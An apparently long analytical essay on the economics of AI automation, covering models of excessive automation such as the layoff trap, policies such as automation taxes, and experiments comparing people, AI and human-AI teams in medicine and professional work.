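New tasks created jobs for people when engineers had to design machines around a known routine. An AI model that can follow instructions for unfamiliar work might do a new task as soon as someone invents it, in which case the task would create no jobs.

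The balancing force depends on cheap labour, so a developer that holds back automation weakens it. If restraint keeps wages high relative to productivity, new tasks for people are less profitable than they would otherwise be.

### Steering technology toward labour

Korinek and Stiglitz consider a planner who cares about workers but cannot simply transfer money to them. If transfers were easy, the planner would choose the most productive technology and share the proceeds. Without transfers, the planner can change who earns what only through the choice of technology.

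In their model of automation, firms divide a range of tasks between machines and workers. In an invented example, machines make up 40 percent of all inputs and labour 60 percent. Output is highest when machines do 40 percent of the tasks, and competition leads firms to automate exactly that share. If output is 100, machine owners receive 40 and workers 60. If a planner limits automation to 30 percent of tasks, their production function implies that output falls to 97.9. Workers then receive 70 percent of output, or 68.5, which is 14 percent more than before, while machine owners' income falls by 27 percent.

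Limiting automation seems to be an inexpensive way to help workers, but someone has to enforce the limit. Before the limit, a task costs the same whether a person or a machine does it. Under the limit, the same number of workers has to cover more tasks and the machines are concentrated in fewer, so labour costs 56 percent more than a machine for the same task. A firm that could evade the limit would save more than a third of the cost of each task it automated. A developer can therefore earn more by selling automation as other developers hold back.

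Korinek and Stiglitz still hope that public-spirited entrepreneurs will voluntarily take workers into account. They note that AI developers already try to avoid discrimination and bias, even when this reduces their profit margins. Judging by their own model, such restraint would be harder to sustain for automation, because when one developer holds back, automating becomes more profitable for the others.

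*Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026), a later version of the work, is more explicit about the limits of steering. Steering does more good where social safety nets are less efficient. As technology devalues labour, the benefits of steering grow up to a critical threshold and then decline, and the best policy shifts toward redistribution. Korinek describes steering in the near term as a way to gain time to build other institutions. If he is right, a developer that preserves human roles for ten years may have done something useful even if the roles then disappear, provided that governments use the time to build those institutions.

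### Why the market might undersupply assisted products

None of this shows a market failure. In Korinek and Stiglitz's basic model, the market outcome is efficient, meaning nobody could gain without someone else losing, and the planner departs from it only to help workers. In their paper on pro-worker AI, Acemoglu and colleagues make the stronger claim that developers and their customers have distorted incentives. They give several reasons, some much better supported than others.

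The best-supported reason concerns rents, or pay above what a worker could earn elsewhere. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour and could earn $22 in another job, and a machine can do the same work for $25. The employer saves $5 by automating. But the economy spends $25 on a machine to free up labour worth only $22 elsewhere, so it is $3 worse off. The worker loses $8, of which $5 goes to the employer and $3 is wasted. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Acemoglu and Restrepo, which found that firms do target automation at high-rent tasks and that this reduces workers' earnings.

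Korinek and Stiglitz reach a similar result with a model in which specialised workers are more productive but harder to replace, so they can demand higher pay. Firms therefore choose less specialised production methods than would be efficient. An assisted product that makes workers indispensable has the same drawback for employers, since the workers may claim much of the gain. When workers can capture such rents, employers will pay more for an autonomous product and less for an assisted one.

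The second reason is path dependence, the tendency of past investment in a technology to make further investment in it profitable. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, leading AI companies have become good at developing automation software and selling it to businesses, and products that assist workers might take sales from that software. A start-up has no such business to protect, but it often builds on a large company's platform and may hope to sell its technology to that company. This explanation is plausible, but Acemoglu and colleagues don't measure the effect. They also concede that the market may correct itself in the longer run if products that assist workers are an unexploited opportunity.

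They also suggest that developers may build automation because they think customers care mainly about cutting costs. Tools that assist workers would then be slow to appear, and customers who might have wanted them would find only immature ones. Some customers may have poor reasons for preferring automation. Korinek and Stiglitz note that managers may find machines easier to manage than people and automate for their own convenience, even when this makes production less efficient. But a customer that automates because the machine is cheaper has made no mistake, and the evidence on buyers' motives is mostly anecdotal.

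The last reason is belief in artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Acemoglu and colleagues think this goal leads researchers to value replacing human abilities over extending them. A company that expects AGI within a few years also has little reason to invest in tools for workers it expects to become obsolete.

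Firms can automate too much out of enthusiasm, which *A Better Way to Think About AI* (Autor and Manyika, 2025) calls an "automation mindset." The paper's example is a "factory of the future" that General Motors opened in Saginaw, Michigan, in 1984, where robots were supposed to leave little need for workers. The robots tried to put Buick bumpers on Cadillacs and spray-painted one another, and the company closed the plant in 1992. But General Motors paid for its mistake, and a rival that kept its workers could have profited from it.

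Belief in AGI is also less clearly a mistake than it was. Autor and Manyika wrote that AI probably would not be ready to fully automate expert work for most of the next decade. Agents have improved a lot since then, so a developer that bet on autonomy in 2025 may have forecast well.

Acemoglu and colleagues admit that assisted products may be undersupplied because they are less profitable or don't work well enough, but doubt that these reasons fully explain the shortage. How much these reasons explain largely determines whether restraint costs a developer money.

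### Gans's demand for an unpriced harm

Gans argues that a case for favouring some technologies has to begin with a harm that market prices leave out, such as pollution. He finds no comparable harm to justify the policies that Acemoglu and colleagues recommend, such as building AI expertise in government and loosening occupational licensing.

The argument about rents meets this demand. The employer in the example treats the full $30 wage as a cost, although $8 of it is a transfer to the worker and uses up no resources. The employer ignores the worker's loss, just as a polluter ignores the harm from smoke. But this justifies favoring assisted products only where pay exceeds what workers could earn elsewhere, since a worker who can easily find another job at the same wage loses little.

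Unemployment also gives firms too much reason to save labour. Employers sometimes pay more than they need to fill a job, so that workers will fear losing it and work harder. At those wages, some people cannot find work. Hiring one of them costs an employer the full wage, but the economy gives up much less by putting an idle person to work. Stiglitz (2014), in *Unemployment and Innovation*, shows that if only unskilled workers face this kind of unemployment, and skilled workers are poor substitutes for them, innovation will favour skilled workers too much.

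Path dependence could also involve an unpriced benefit, because competitors learn for free from the first company to work out how an AI system should assist a nurse. They also learn for free from the first company to automate a call centre. This benefit would justify favouring products that assist workers only if they generated more free knowledge than autonomous ones, and Acemoglu and colleagues give no evidence that they do. Cost-conscious buyers and believers in AGI do not fit Gans's description unless other people bear the consequences of their mistakes.

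Korinek and Stiglitz add that jobs give people meaning, identity and companionship, and that markets do not price these benefits efficiently. A firm deciding whether to automate may consider only the wages it would save. These benefits are a real candidate for Gans's missing price, but they are hard to measure, and some jobs offer very little of them. Firms may also ignore that when they lay people off, other firms lose customers.

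### When temporary support can last

If assisted products need help only until they catch up, a developer or a government could afford to support them for a while. The best-known argument that temporary support can have lasting effects comes from climate economics. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy that can produce with "clean" or "dirty" inputs. In the model, if the two are close enough substitutes, temporary taxes and subsidies can redirect innovation toward clean inputs, and growth can then continue without further intervention.

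This works because researchers build on earlier research. In Acemoglu's lecture notes, a number δ measures how much research on each of two technologies depends on that technology's own past progress. If δ is 0, every advance helps research on both equally, and if δ is 1, advances in one don't help research on the other, which is roughly true of solar panels and coal mining.

A technology that is ahead therefore has an advantage in research, which grows with δ. It also has a disadvantage, because its progress has already made its products plentiful and cheap, so a further improvement earns less. The closer substitutes the two technologies are, the smaller this disadvantage becomes. Putting the two together, the return to research on the leading technology, relative to the one behind, is proportional to:

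lead^(δ − 1/σ)

Here the lead is the ratio of the two technologies' accumulated progress, and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between them. If σ is greater than 1/δ, the exponent is positive and a lead attracts research that widens it, until all research goes to one technology, usually the one that started far enough ahead.

Fossil fuel technology started far ahead of clean energy, so without intervention it keeps attracting the research. Once support has advanced clean energy enough to make research on it more profitable, the support can stop. The 2012 paper recommends both a carbon tax and research subsidies, because a tax alone would have to be higher. Delaying intervention lets dirty technology improve further, which makes the eventual transition take longer.

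### One base model, two kinds of product

Assisted and autonomous AI products share much more technology than solar panels and coal do. They often run on the same base model, the large general-purpose AI model that a product is built on. Acemoglu and colleagues write that pro-worker AI "is not a fundamentally distinct technology" but a different vision of how to use existing and emerging ones. An advance in the base model improves both kinds of product, so δ should be lower.

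The value of δ makes a big difference to the result. Suppose autonomous products have four times the accumulated progress of assisted ones, and σ is 3. If δ were 1, as in the climate case, the return to research on autonomous products, relative to assisted ones, would be 2.5 times as high as if the two were level, and the gap would keep growing. If δ is 0.2, the relative return is only 0.83 times as high, so the lead makes further research on autonomous products less attractive. At that δ, the lead would reinforce itself only if σ exceeded 5.

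A low δ lets a developer of assisted products start late without being shut out. But it also means that once a subsidy ends, research drifts back to the mix that prices and market sizes favour, because there is no tipping point for the subsidy to push it past. Preserving human roles would then need permanent support, which is much harder for a single company to provide.

The products built on the base model are more distinct. Autor and Manyika argue that a tool that tries and fails to automate a task usually makes a poor assistant too. They compare an aircraft's autopilot, which can hand control back to startled pilots in an emergency, with the head-up display, which shows flight data in the pilot's line of sight and leaves the pilot flying. Airlines found that planes had fewer tail strikes and tyre blowouts when pilots landed with these displays than when automatic systems landed the planes.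 Designing a good display takes knowledge that developers don't gain from working on autopilots. In AI, the equivalent might be knowing when to interrupt a doctor or how to show that an answer is uncertain. Temporary support for such research could have a more lasting effect.

How much of the relevant progress happens in each layer is an empirical question, and Acemoglu says δ is hard to measure in practice. My guess is that the base model matters more in routine office work than in cockpits or operating theatres, where the product's design can determine whether anyone uses it.

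The formula also assumes that shared progress helps both sides equally, which may not be true of AI. In the earlier support centre example, the assisted worker was the better choice only if a mistake cost more than a certain amount, and halving the agent's extra errors doubled that amount. A better base model also makes the worker's assistant more useful, but it removes some of the errors that the worker was there to prevent. Money that a developer spends on a better model for its assisted products could therefore help autonomous ones more.

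Temporary support has a lasting effect only when customers readily switch between the two kinds of product, as they might in routine customer service. But a restrained developer would lose those customers first, before its support had time to work. Where a doctor or lawyer has to sign the work, customers cannot switch so easily. The developer keeps them, but any change it makes to the direction of invention is less likely to last once the support ends.

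AI products that assist experts may even supply the training data for agents that replace those products. When an expert corrects an AI assistant, the correction is an example of expert judgement that a developer could use to train an agent. Acemoglu and colleagues propose intellectual property protection for workers' expertise, which could limit this use. Without such protection, a developer that wants its support for human roles to last would have to give up some of the most valuable data its products generate.

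## Why customers may automate more than they jointly want

When a firm lays off workers, they spend less, but most of the spending they cut would have gone to other firms. Each firm may therefore buy more automation than firms would choose if they decided together. If so, an AI developer's customers would be better off jointly limiting their use of autonomous products, but if the developer held such a product back, each customer would still have a reason to buy it elsewhere.

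An economic model published in March 2026 shows how this can happen even among firms that understand it perfectly well.

### How each firm decides

The model has N identical firms that sell the same product. A person costs w per task and AI costs c, so automating a task saves s = w − c. Workers spend a share λ of their income on the sector's goods. A displaced worker recovers a fraction η of the lost pay, for instance through a new job or benefits. Each automated task therefore reduces the sector's sales by:

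ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

Suppose a person costs $20 a task and AI costs $6, so automating a task saves the firm $14. If η is 0.3, the displaced worker also loses $14, though the two amounts match only by coincidence. If λ is 0.5, the worker would have spent half of that in the sector, so the sector's sales fall by $7. If five firms share sales equally, the one that automated the task loses only $1.40 in sales and its rivals lose the other $5.60.

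Fitting AI into a business also costs money, and it gets harder as the firm goes on. Once a firm has automated a share α of its tasks, integrating AI into the next one costs kα. With k at $20, that is $2 after a tenth of the tasks and $10 after half of them. The firm stops when the integration cost and its own share of the lost sales together equal the saving:

firm's choice: α = (s − ℓ/N) / k

If the firms could set a common rate to maximise their combined profit, they would count all of the lost sales:

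joint optimum: α = (s − ℓ) / k

Both shares must lie between 0 and 100 percent. In the example, the joint optimum is to automate 35 percent of tasks. A single firm would choose that rate because it has no rivals to bear part of the loss. The table compares each outcome with having no automation, and its dollar amounts are averages over all tasks.

| Number of firms | Firm's own lost sales per automated task | Tasks automated | Owners' gain per task | Workers' loss per task |
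|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.00 | 35% | $1.23 | $4.90 |
| 2 | $3.50 | 52.5% | $0.92 | $7.35 |
| 5 | $1.40 | 63% | $0.44 | $8.82 |
| Very many | Almost nothing | Nearly 70% | Almost nothing | Nearly $9.80 |

With these numbers, owners in a very crowded market gain almost nothing from automating 70 percent of the work, because lost sales and integration costs offset nearly all the savings. Workers lose nearly half their income.

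### Why knowing about the problem doesn't help

A firm's profit per task, compared with a world without automation, is:

α(s − ℓ/N) − kα²/2 − (ℓ/N) × (sum of rivals' automated shares)

The firm controls α, which doesn't appear in the last term, so its rivals' layoffs cost it the same amount of money whatever it does. Its best choice is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is the same whether its rivals automate everything or nothing.

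Suppose five firms have all promised to limit automation to 35 percent. If one breaks the promise and goes to 63 percent, it gains about $0.78 per task, while the other four lose about $1.57 between them. If the others were already at 63 percent, a firm that cut back to 35 percent would lose the same $0.78. Assurance that everyone else will cooperate would therefore not change any firm's decision, though it is enough in some other situations.

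Without integration costs, each firm automates either every task or none. Suppose AI costs $15 a task, so automation saves only $5 but still removes $7 of sales. With two firms, the one that automates a task saves $5 and bears $3.50 of the lost sales, so both automate everything. Each then also bears $3.50 from the other's automation and ends up $2 per task worse off than if neither had automated, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

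Better AI can widen the gap between how much firms automate and how much would be best for them jointly. If AI produces more per task than a person does, each firm also expects to gain market share by automating. Because every firm automates more for this reason, none of them gains share. The joint optimum stays the same because total spending in the model depends on incomes, not on how much the firms produce. The paper acknowledges that this assumption understates the benefit to buyers, who get more goods for each dollar.

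### Which policies change the decision

A universal basic income raises everyone's spending but doesn't change how much a firm saves or loses by automating one more task, so firms automate just as much. It may also attract new firms to the sector, which widens the gap between how much firms automate and how much they jointly want to. A proportional tax on profits doesn't change the decision either, since whatever maximises a firm's profit also maximises what it keeps after tax.

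Support for displaced workers narrows the gap but doesn't preserve their roles. If wage insurance or retraining raised η from 0.3 to 0.6, lost sales per automated task would fall from $7 to $4. The joint optimum would rise from 35 to 50 percent, and the five firms would automate 66 percent instead of 63. The gap would narrow mainly because layoffs would reduce sales less.

Giving workers a share of profits returns some of the lost spending to the sector but has little effect on automation. Even if the five firms gave workers all their profits, they would still automate about 58 percent of tasks. The firms wouldn't share profits voluntarily anyway, because each dollar a firm shared would bring back only ten cents in sales.

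An agreement among firms restrains only the firms that join it. If three of the five acted together, they would automate 49 percent while the other two stayed at 63 percent. The two outsiders would benefit from the agreement without limiting their own automation, and each member would earn more by breaking it. Firms also can't easily see how much of a rival's work AI does. By the time they found out that a member had broken the agreement, it would already have spent the money on automation, so threatening to retaliate would not undo it.

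Only a tax on each automated task brings firms to the joint optimum. The right rate is the part of the loss that falls on rivals, which is $5.60 in the example with five firms. If the government spent the revenue on retraining that helped displaced workers earn more, the tax could fall over time. The United States currently favours automation, with an effective tax of 25.5 percent on labour and 5 percent on software and equipment, according to MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026). If only one country taxed automation, firms might automate abroad instead.

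### How much the result depends on the sector

The example assumes that workers spend half their income in the sector that employs them, which isn't true of bank employees, for instance. If that share, λ, were 0.05, each automated task would reduce sales by only $0.70. The joint optimum would then be to automate 66.5 percent of tasks, while a large number of competing firms would automate nearly 70 percent. The gap would be 3.5 points instead of 35.

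λ can be as high as 0.5 only if the sector sells half of everything its workers buy, and a sector that broad has thousands of firms. An industry with two or five firms will usually have a small λ, so the most striking comparison in the table, between one firm and many, is the least likely to describe a real industry.

According to the paper that introduced the model, looking at one sector understates the problem, since layoffs in any sector reduce spending in all of them. This may be true of the total damage, but most of it then falls on firms in other industries, so banks, for example, have little reason to want restraint among banks. The group that might jointly prefer less automation is something like the whole economy, which is much harder to organise than five competitors.

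Exports weaken the case further, because a manufacturer that sells abroad can lay off local workers without losing many customers, and foreign rivals may take its sales if it holds back. The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the sector. If they spent 30 percent there, the five firms would automate about 61 percent of tasks instead of 63.

Falling wages would have a larger effect. If pay dropped from $20 to $12 a task while AI still cost $6, a large number of firms would automate 30 percent of tasks instead of 70 percent, and the joint optimum would be 9 percent. People would keep most of the work but earn 40 percent less per task.

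The basic model also leaves out new tasks for people. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, cheaper labour encourages firms to invent them. If displaced workers ended up in better-paid jobs, η would be above 1, each layoff would increase spending, and firms would automate too little. In past transitions, workers often did move into better-paid jobs eventually. But studies of displaced workers find large and lasting losses, so it is safer to assume that η is below 1 for the people who lose their jobs.

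### Whether the lost spending is really lost

Firms in the basic model produce the same amount however much they automate. When spending falls, the price falls until everything sells, so people who still have jobs pay less for the same goods. The model includes the sellers' lost revenue but not the buyers' savings. Its conclusion that both owners and workers lose is therefore about money incomes, and it overstates the loss in what people can buy.

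Prices are also central to an objection the economist Brian Albrecht raised in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*. He was responding to a Citrini Research scenario in which displaced workers spend less, firms invest in more AI, and the cycle repeats with "no natural brake". Albrecht replied that prices are the brake, because when supply goes up, the price falls and people buy more.

This objection is stronger against Citrini's scenario than against the model, which has no spiral because firms choose a definite automation rate once and stop there. But the model does assume that a lower price never leads anyone to spend more in the sector. Where demand responds strongly enough to price, as it could for the firm that drafts wills, automating part of the work can increase both sales and employment.

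A deeper problem with the idea of lost spending is that others may spend the money workers no longer receive. Much of it goes to owners, who save more of their income than workers do. In a smoothly working economy, the extra saving pushes interest rates down until someone else borrows the money and spends or invests it. The model's creators accept that their argument for a tax fails in such an economy. They think it survives when interest rates are too close to zero to fall far enough, or when displaced workers cannot borrow.

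*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) models the effects of automation on the whole economy. Workers spend everything they earn, while capitalists save a larger share as they get richer. As AI takes over more tasks, income moves from workers to capitalists. If the central bank does nothing, consumption falls, firms expect weak sales and invest less, and output drops even though productivity has risen. Each firm automates to increase its own profits, but the combined sales and profits of all firms can fall.

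If the central bank instead keeps everyone employed, the same advance in AI causes a boom. Investment rises first. Workers' consumption rises later, because they receive a smaller share of a much larger output. Full employment is hard for the central bank to maintain. Real wages have to fall at first for firms to keep hiring, and since employers rarely cut pay in money terms, this requires inflation. Later, weak consumption may require interest rates below zero. Fornaro and Wolf therefore recommend subsidising employment or cutting taxes on labour, which makes workers cheaper to employ and supports their incomes.

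They say they are not predicting a slump. Their work suggests that customers' joint interest in restraint would be strong in a slump that policy failed to prevent but could disappear in a well-managed boom. Mass layoffs accompanied by falling profits would be good evidence for the trap, but the economists who proposed it say that displacement has not yet been large or fast enough to produce that pattern.

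### Too much automation without any rivalry

Automation can be excessive even without firms taking each other's customers. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) models a single firm that represents all producers and can automate one of two occupations. When it does, pay in that occupation falls and workers try to move to the other one, but openings come at random, some workers go through unemployment or retraining first, and old skills are worth less in the new job.

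Displaced workers have low incomes for some years and higher ones later. They would like to borrow against the later income, but lenders won't lend them enough, so an extra dollar in the first few years is unusually valuable to them. The firm decides how much to automate using the market interest rate, which reflects the preferences of people who can save and borrow freely. It therefore gives early losses less weight than the displaced workers who bear them would.

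In the basic model, a tax on automation combined with measures that influence job changes can make displaced workers better off without making other workers worse off. The inefficiency would remain even if all the customer firms merged, because the merged firm's profits don't depend on whether its former employees can cover their living expenses.

Beraja and Zorzi then fitted a richer model to the American economy, including changes in wages by occupation since 1980. Without intervention, half of the eventual automation takes 16 years. The best policy extends this to 22 years by taxing automation investment. The tax starts at about 5 percent, rises to 7 percent over a decade and is close to zero by year 25. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.80 percent of their consumption. In this version, however, other workers lose 0.19 percent and new generations lose 0.08 percent. The overall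 gain is 0.20 percent.

That gain is modest, and it depends on how one builds the model. An early draft of Beraja and Zorzi (2022) reported 4 percent, twenty times the published figure. Slowing automation looks better when compared with direct help. Wage supplements that delivered the same benefit would cost about $20,000 for the average displaced worker, and far more in total than the United States budgets for workers displaced by trade.

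The argument may apply less well to some of the people AI affects. Beraja and Zorzi observe that industrial robots and automated tills tend to displace workers with little savings, whereas AI that processes language tends to affect better-paid people who can borrow more easily. Higher earners still run out of savings if they are out of work for long enough, but the theory supports slowing the automation of a call centre more than that of a law firm.

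It also supports delay rather than permanent protection. A developer that held back an autonomous product for several years could in principle do some of what the tax does by giving people time to move. But it would have to hold back across a whole occupation, and its policy would apply only to its own customers, while the tax applies to every firm.

### What a developer could do about it

The two theories have different implications for AI developers trying to sell restraint. In the layoff trap, customer firms would gain from a limit on automation that applied to all of them. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, such a limit would mainly benefit displaced workers, so the firms have no reason of their own to want one.

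Even in the trap, a developer can't persuade customers one at a time to automate less. If one of the five firms stopped at 35 percent, that firm would lose $0.78 per task and the developer would lose $1.68 in sales, assuming the developer receives the full $6 for each task its AI performs. If the developer compensated the firm, the firm's four rivals would benefit most.

A developer that supplied all five firms could enforce an agreed limit on automation much more easily than the firms could, because it could see how much each firm used its AI and refuse to supply more. The firms cannot see each other's use. This arrangement would solve the problem of cheating, although competition authorities might regard it as a cartel. It would work only while the firms had no other source of AI, since a second developer or a good open-weight model would let any of them exceed the limit.

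A sole developer might reduce automation without caring about workers. Suppose supplying the AI costs $6 per task. Competition between developers pushes the price down to about $6, and the five firms automate 63 percent of tasks. A developer with no competitors would earn the most by charging $12.30, and the firms would then automate only 31.5 percent, slightly below the original joint optimum. The high price reduces automation much as a tax would, except that the developer keeps the money.

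A dominant developer can limit automation by making AI expensive or rationing it. A dominant customer firm can still buy AI at the going price, but it has less reason to automate because it bears more of the lost sales itself. This deterrent is likely to be small in most industries, because workers spend so little of their pay in their employer's industry. The model also assumes that monopolies produce as much as competing firms would. A real monopoly might restrict output to raise its price, and would then need fewer workers.

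If integration became cheap enough, customers would no longer have even a joint interest in restraint. If k fell from $20 to $14 in the example, a large number of competing firms would automate practically everything, though as a group they would still prefer to stop at half. If it fell to $7, they would jointly prefer to automate everything as well, and an automation tax that corrected only the loss of sales would have nothing to correct. For that case, the paper that presents the model recommends a basic income funded by a tax on profits, which would support displaced workers but would not give them back a role in production.

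## Experiments on whether people still add value beside AI

A firm has a reason to keep a person beside its AI if the two together outperform the AI alone by enough to cover the person's wage. In that case, a product that combines them can compete even if no firm holds back on automation. Experiments can test this only if they include the AI working alone. Many trials compare people who have AI with people who don't, which shows whether AI helps people but not whether people improve on what the AI does alone.

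Two well-known studies tested whether AI helps workers but did not give the same work to AI alone, so they do not show whether a firm could do without the workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that support agents at one company resolved about 15 percent more issues per hour with an AI assistant that suggested replies. In a trial by the evaluation group METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, though the models were from early 2025 and much weaker than today's.

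### Which side is stronger

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. A firm that cared only about the quality measured would therefore have done better, on average, to use whichever was stronger by itself.

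The effect depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people were better, adding the AI raised performance by 0.46 standard deviations over people alone. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. In more than 95 percent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, and Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong. They cite an experiment repeated on different tasks with an AI that was 73 percent accurate. People identifying birds scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer.

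Most of these experiments asked people to choose between fixed options. In the few that asked for open-ended content, such as text or images, human-AI pairs seemed to do better than either people or AI alone, although that result could be due to chance. The experiments also used old models. But if people still improve results on tasks they do better than the AI and worsen them on the rest, then as AI improves, people will start to worsen results on tasks where they once helped.

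In 2023 Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues reported an experiment with professional radiologists reading chest X-rays. Seeing an AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, even though the AI was more accurate than most of them. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both drew largely on the same image. Seeing the patient's history, which the AI didn't have, did help. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give each case to a radiologist or to the AI and rarely to both. Radiologists would then keep a role, but the hospital would want an autonomous product for the other cases. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that tested such a division of labour by assigning separate parts of the work to people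 and AI in advance.

### Doctors with newer models

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians, half of them using GPT-4, worked through written cases. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in a later trial about how to treat patients, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it, but they took longer and did not clearly beat the model alone.

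One explanation is that the doctors didn't know how to use a chatbot. *From Tool to Teammate* tested a more structured way of working with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI each made a diagnosis, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians did clearly better this way than with traditional resources, but they still scored slightly below the AI alone, by a margin too small to rule out chance.

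Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer exam-style questions, first unaided and then after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. They report the doctors' gain in accuracy, and their counts also show that the AI was right in 644 of the same 736 decisions.

| Participants and model | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
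|---|---|---|---|
| 50 physicians, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | About 90% |
| 70 clinicians, customised GPT | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on who went first | 90% |
| 46 dermatology physicians, Llama 4 Scout | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The dermatology counts also show how much the doctors could have added. In 48 decisions the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, so someone who always knew which of them to believe would have been right 94 percent of the time. The doctors were less accurate than the AI because they rejected its advice in 61 of the 171 cases where it was right and they were wrong at first, and gave up their own correct answer in 17 of the 48 where it was wrong. Sources made them more likely to trust the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When a doctor thought a source supported the AI's wrong answer, the doctor abandoned a correct one in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25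 when no source seemed to support it.

A person can raise accuracy by at most the AI's own error rate. The model in that trial was far from the best available. When the same system ran on GPT-5, it answered 93 percent of a larger set of such questions correctly, so even a perfect human partner could add only seven percentage points.

Exam questions may be too easy for the models, and real referrals leave physicians more room to add something. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) used questions that general physicians had sent to specialists, and randomised 101 physicians to answer some with GPT-5.4 and some without AI. The AI improved the physicians' answers, but they still scored below those of many AI systems working alone. Physicians often left out useful recommendations that GPT-5.4 had made. If they had included these, the combined answers would have beaten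 both the physicians and the AI. Physicians using the AI exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it on average, so practice or a better interface might recover some of the missed improvement.

The form of the advice can matter too. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a radiology experiment in which physicians given either a standard answer or a list of possible diagnoses were not clearly more accurate than unaided physicians, but the format of the advice had a large overall effect on accuracy.

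Written cases also put the doctor at a disadvantage, because someone has already questioned and examined the patient and typed up the findings. An AI that scores 90 percent on these cases may still be unable to gather the findings itself. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a test closer to clinical practice, in which doctors reached a correct diagnosis in 75 percent of simulated consultations with a live AI assistant and 65 percent without. But this again shows only that AI helps doctors, who still conducted the interviews.

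### Professional work and its price

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of office work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations. For 220 of these tasks, other experts compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models tested, matched or beat the professional on 47.6 percent of the 220 tasks. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9 percent, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. EconoTimes noted in October 2026 that OpenAI had reported no result for its later model, GPT-6 Astra.

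These tasks come with full instructions and require no conversation with colleagues or clients. When the researchers cut the instructions by more than half, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. On Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report in *GDPx*, a benchmark of harder work in chip design, quantitative trading and other lucrative fields, that the best model scores just 12 percent. The two benchmarks are scored differently, so their figures can't be directly compared, but the best models evidently still fail at a lot of expert work.

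GDPval compares AI alone with people alone. It didn't test them together, but Patwardhan and colleagues estimate what that would cost. An expert takes nearly seven hours to do a task and costs $361, while GPT-5 costs 474 times less. If the expert first checks GPT-5's attempt, for $86, and redoes the task whenever the attempt isn't good enough, the work is only 1.18 times cheaper than having the expert do it alone. Most of the saving disappears because GPT-5's work was good enough only 39 percent of the time.

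Suppose a better model's work is good enough in 84.9 percent of attempts, as GPT-5.5's is if ties count, and checking and redoing cost the same as before. Excluding the model's small fee, the expert's work costs about $141 a task instead of $306, but the expert improves only 15 tasks in every hundred instead of 61. Each improvement therefore costs about $930, up from about $500. So the better the model, the more a poor piece of work has to cost a firm before checking is worth the expense, as with the agents in the earlier support-centre example.

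When other experts judged the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated its work acceptable but not as good as the professional's. They called about 3 percent of the failures catastrophic. Few firms would pay $930 to improve an acceptable report, and although many would pay it to avoid a catastrophe, they can't tell in advance which tasks to check. The estimate also leaves out mistakes in the professional's own work, which biases it in the human's favor.

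*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect people to keep part of most tasks. Making an AI system good is fairly cheap, but making it nearly perfect is disproportionately expensive, so a firm often does best to stop short of that and let people handle the rest. The researchers fitted their model to computer vision and found that a firm developing its own system would profitably automate only about 11 percent of the relevant labour costs, mostly by automating parts of tasks. However, a supplier that sells one system to every firm can spread the cost of accuracy over all of them, and the model predicts that firms adopting such a system will usually automate most of the task. Leading AI developers are suppliers of this kind, so the result for firms that develop their own systems probably doesn't describe these developers' customers.

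### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether people keep an advantage over AI in work that depends on judgement. It gave 24 experts and 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The experts and models only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. The same AI agent wrote and ran the code for all of them, so a model could not win by programming faster. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single high-end chip.

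The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert on each task. The plausible range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.4, mostly because there were so few tasks. An average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

The experts still did some things better. The strongest of them began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Another leading model, Claude Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. Most research also has no ready-made score to aim at. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, two models' efficiency fell by roughly half, although four tasks are too few to be sure. The experiments also didn't require anyone to decide which problem was worth studying.

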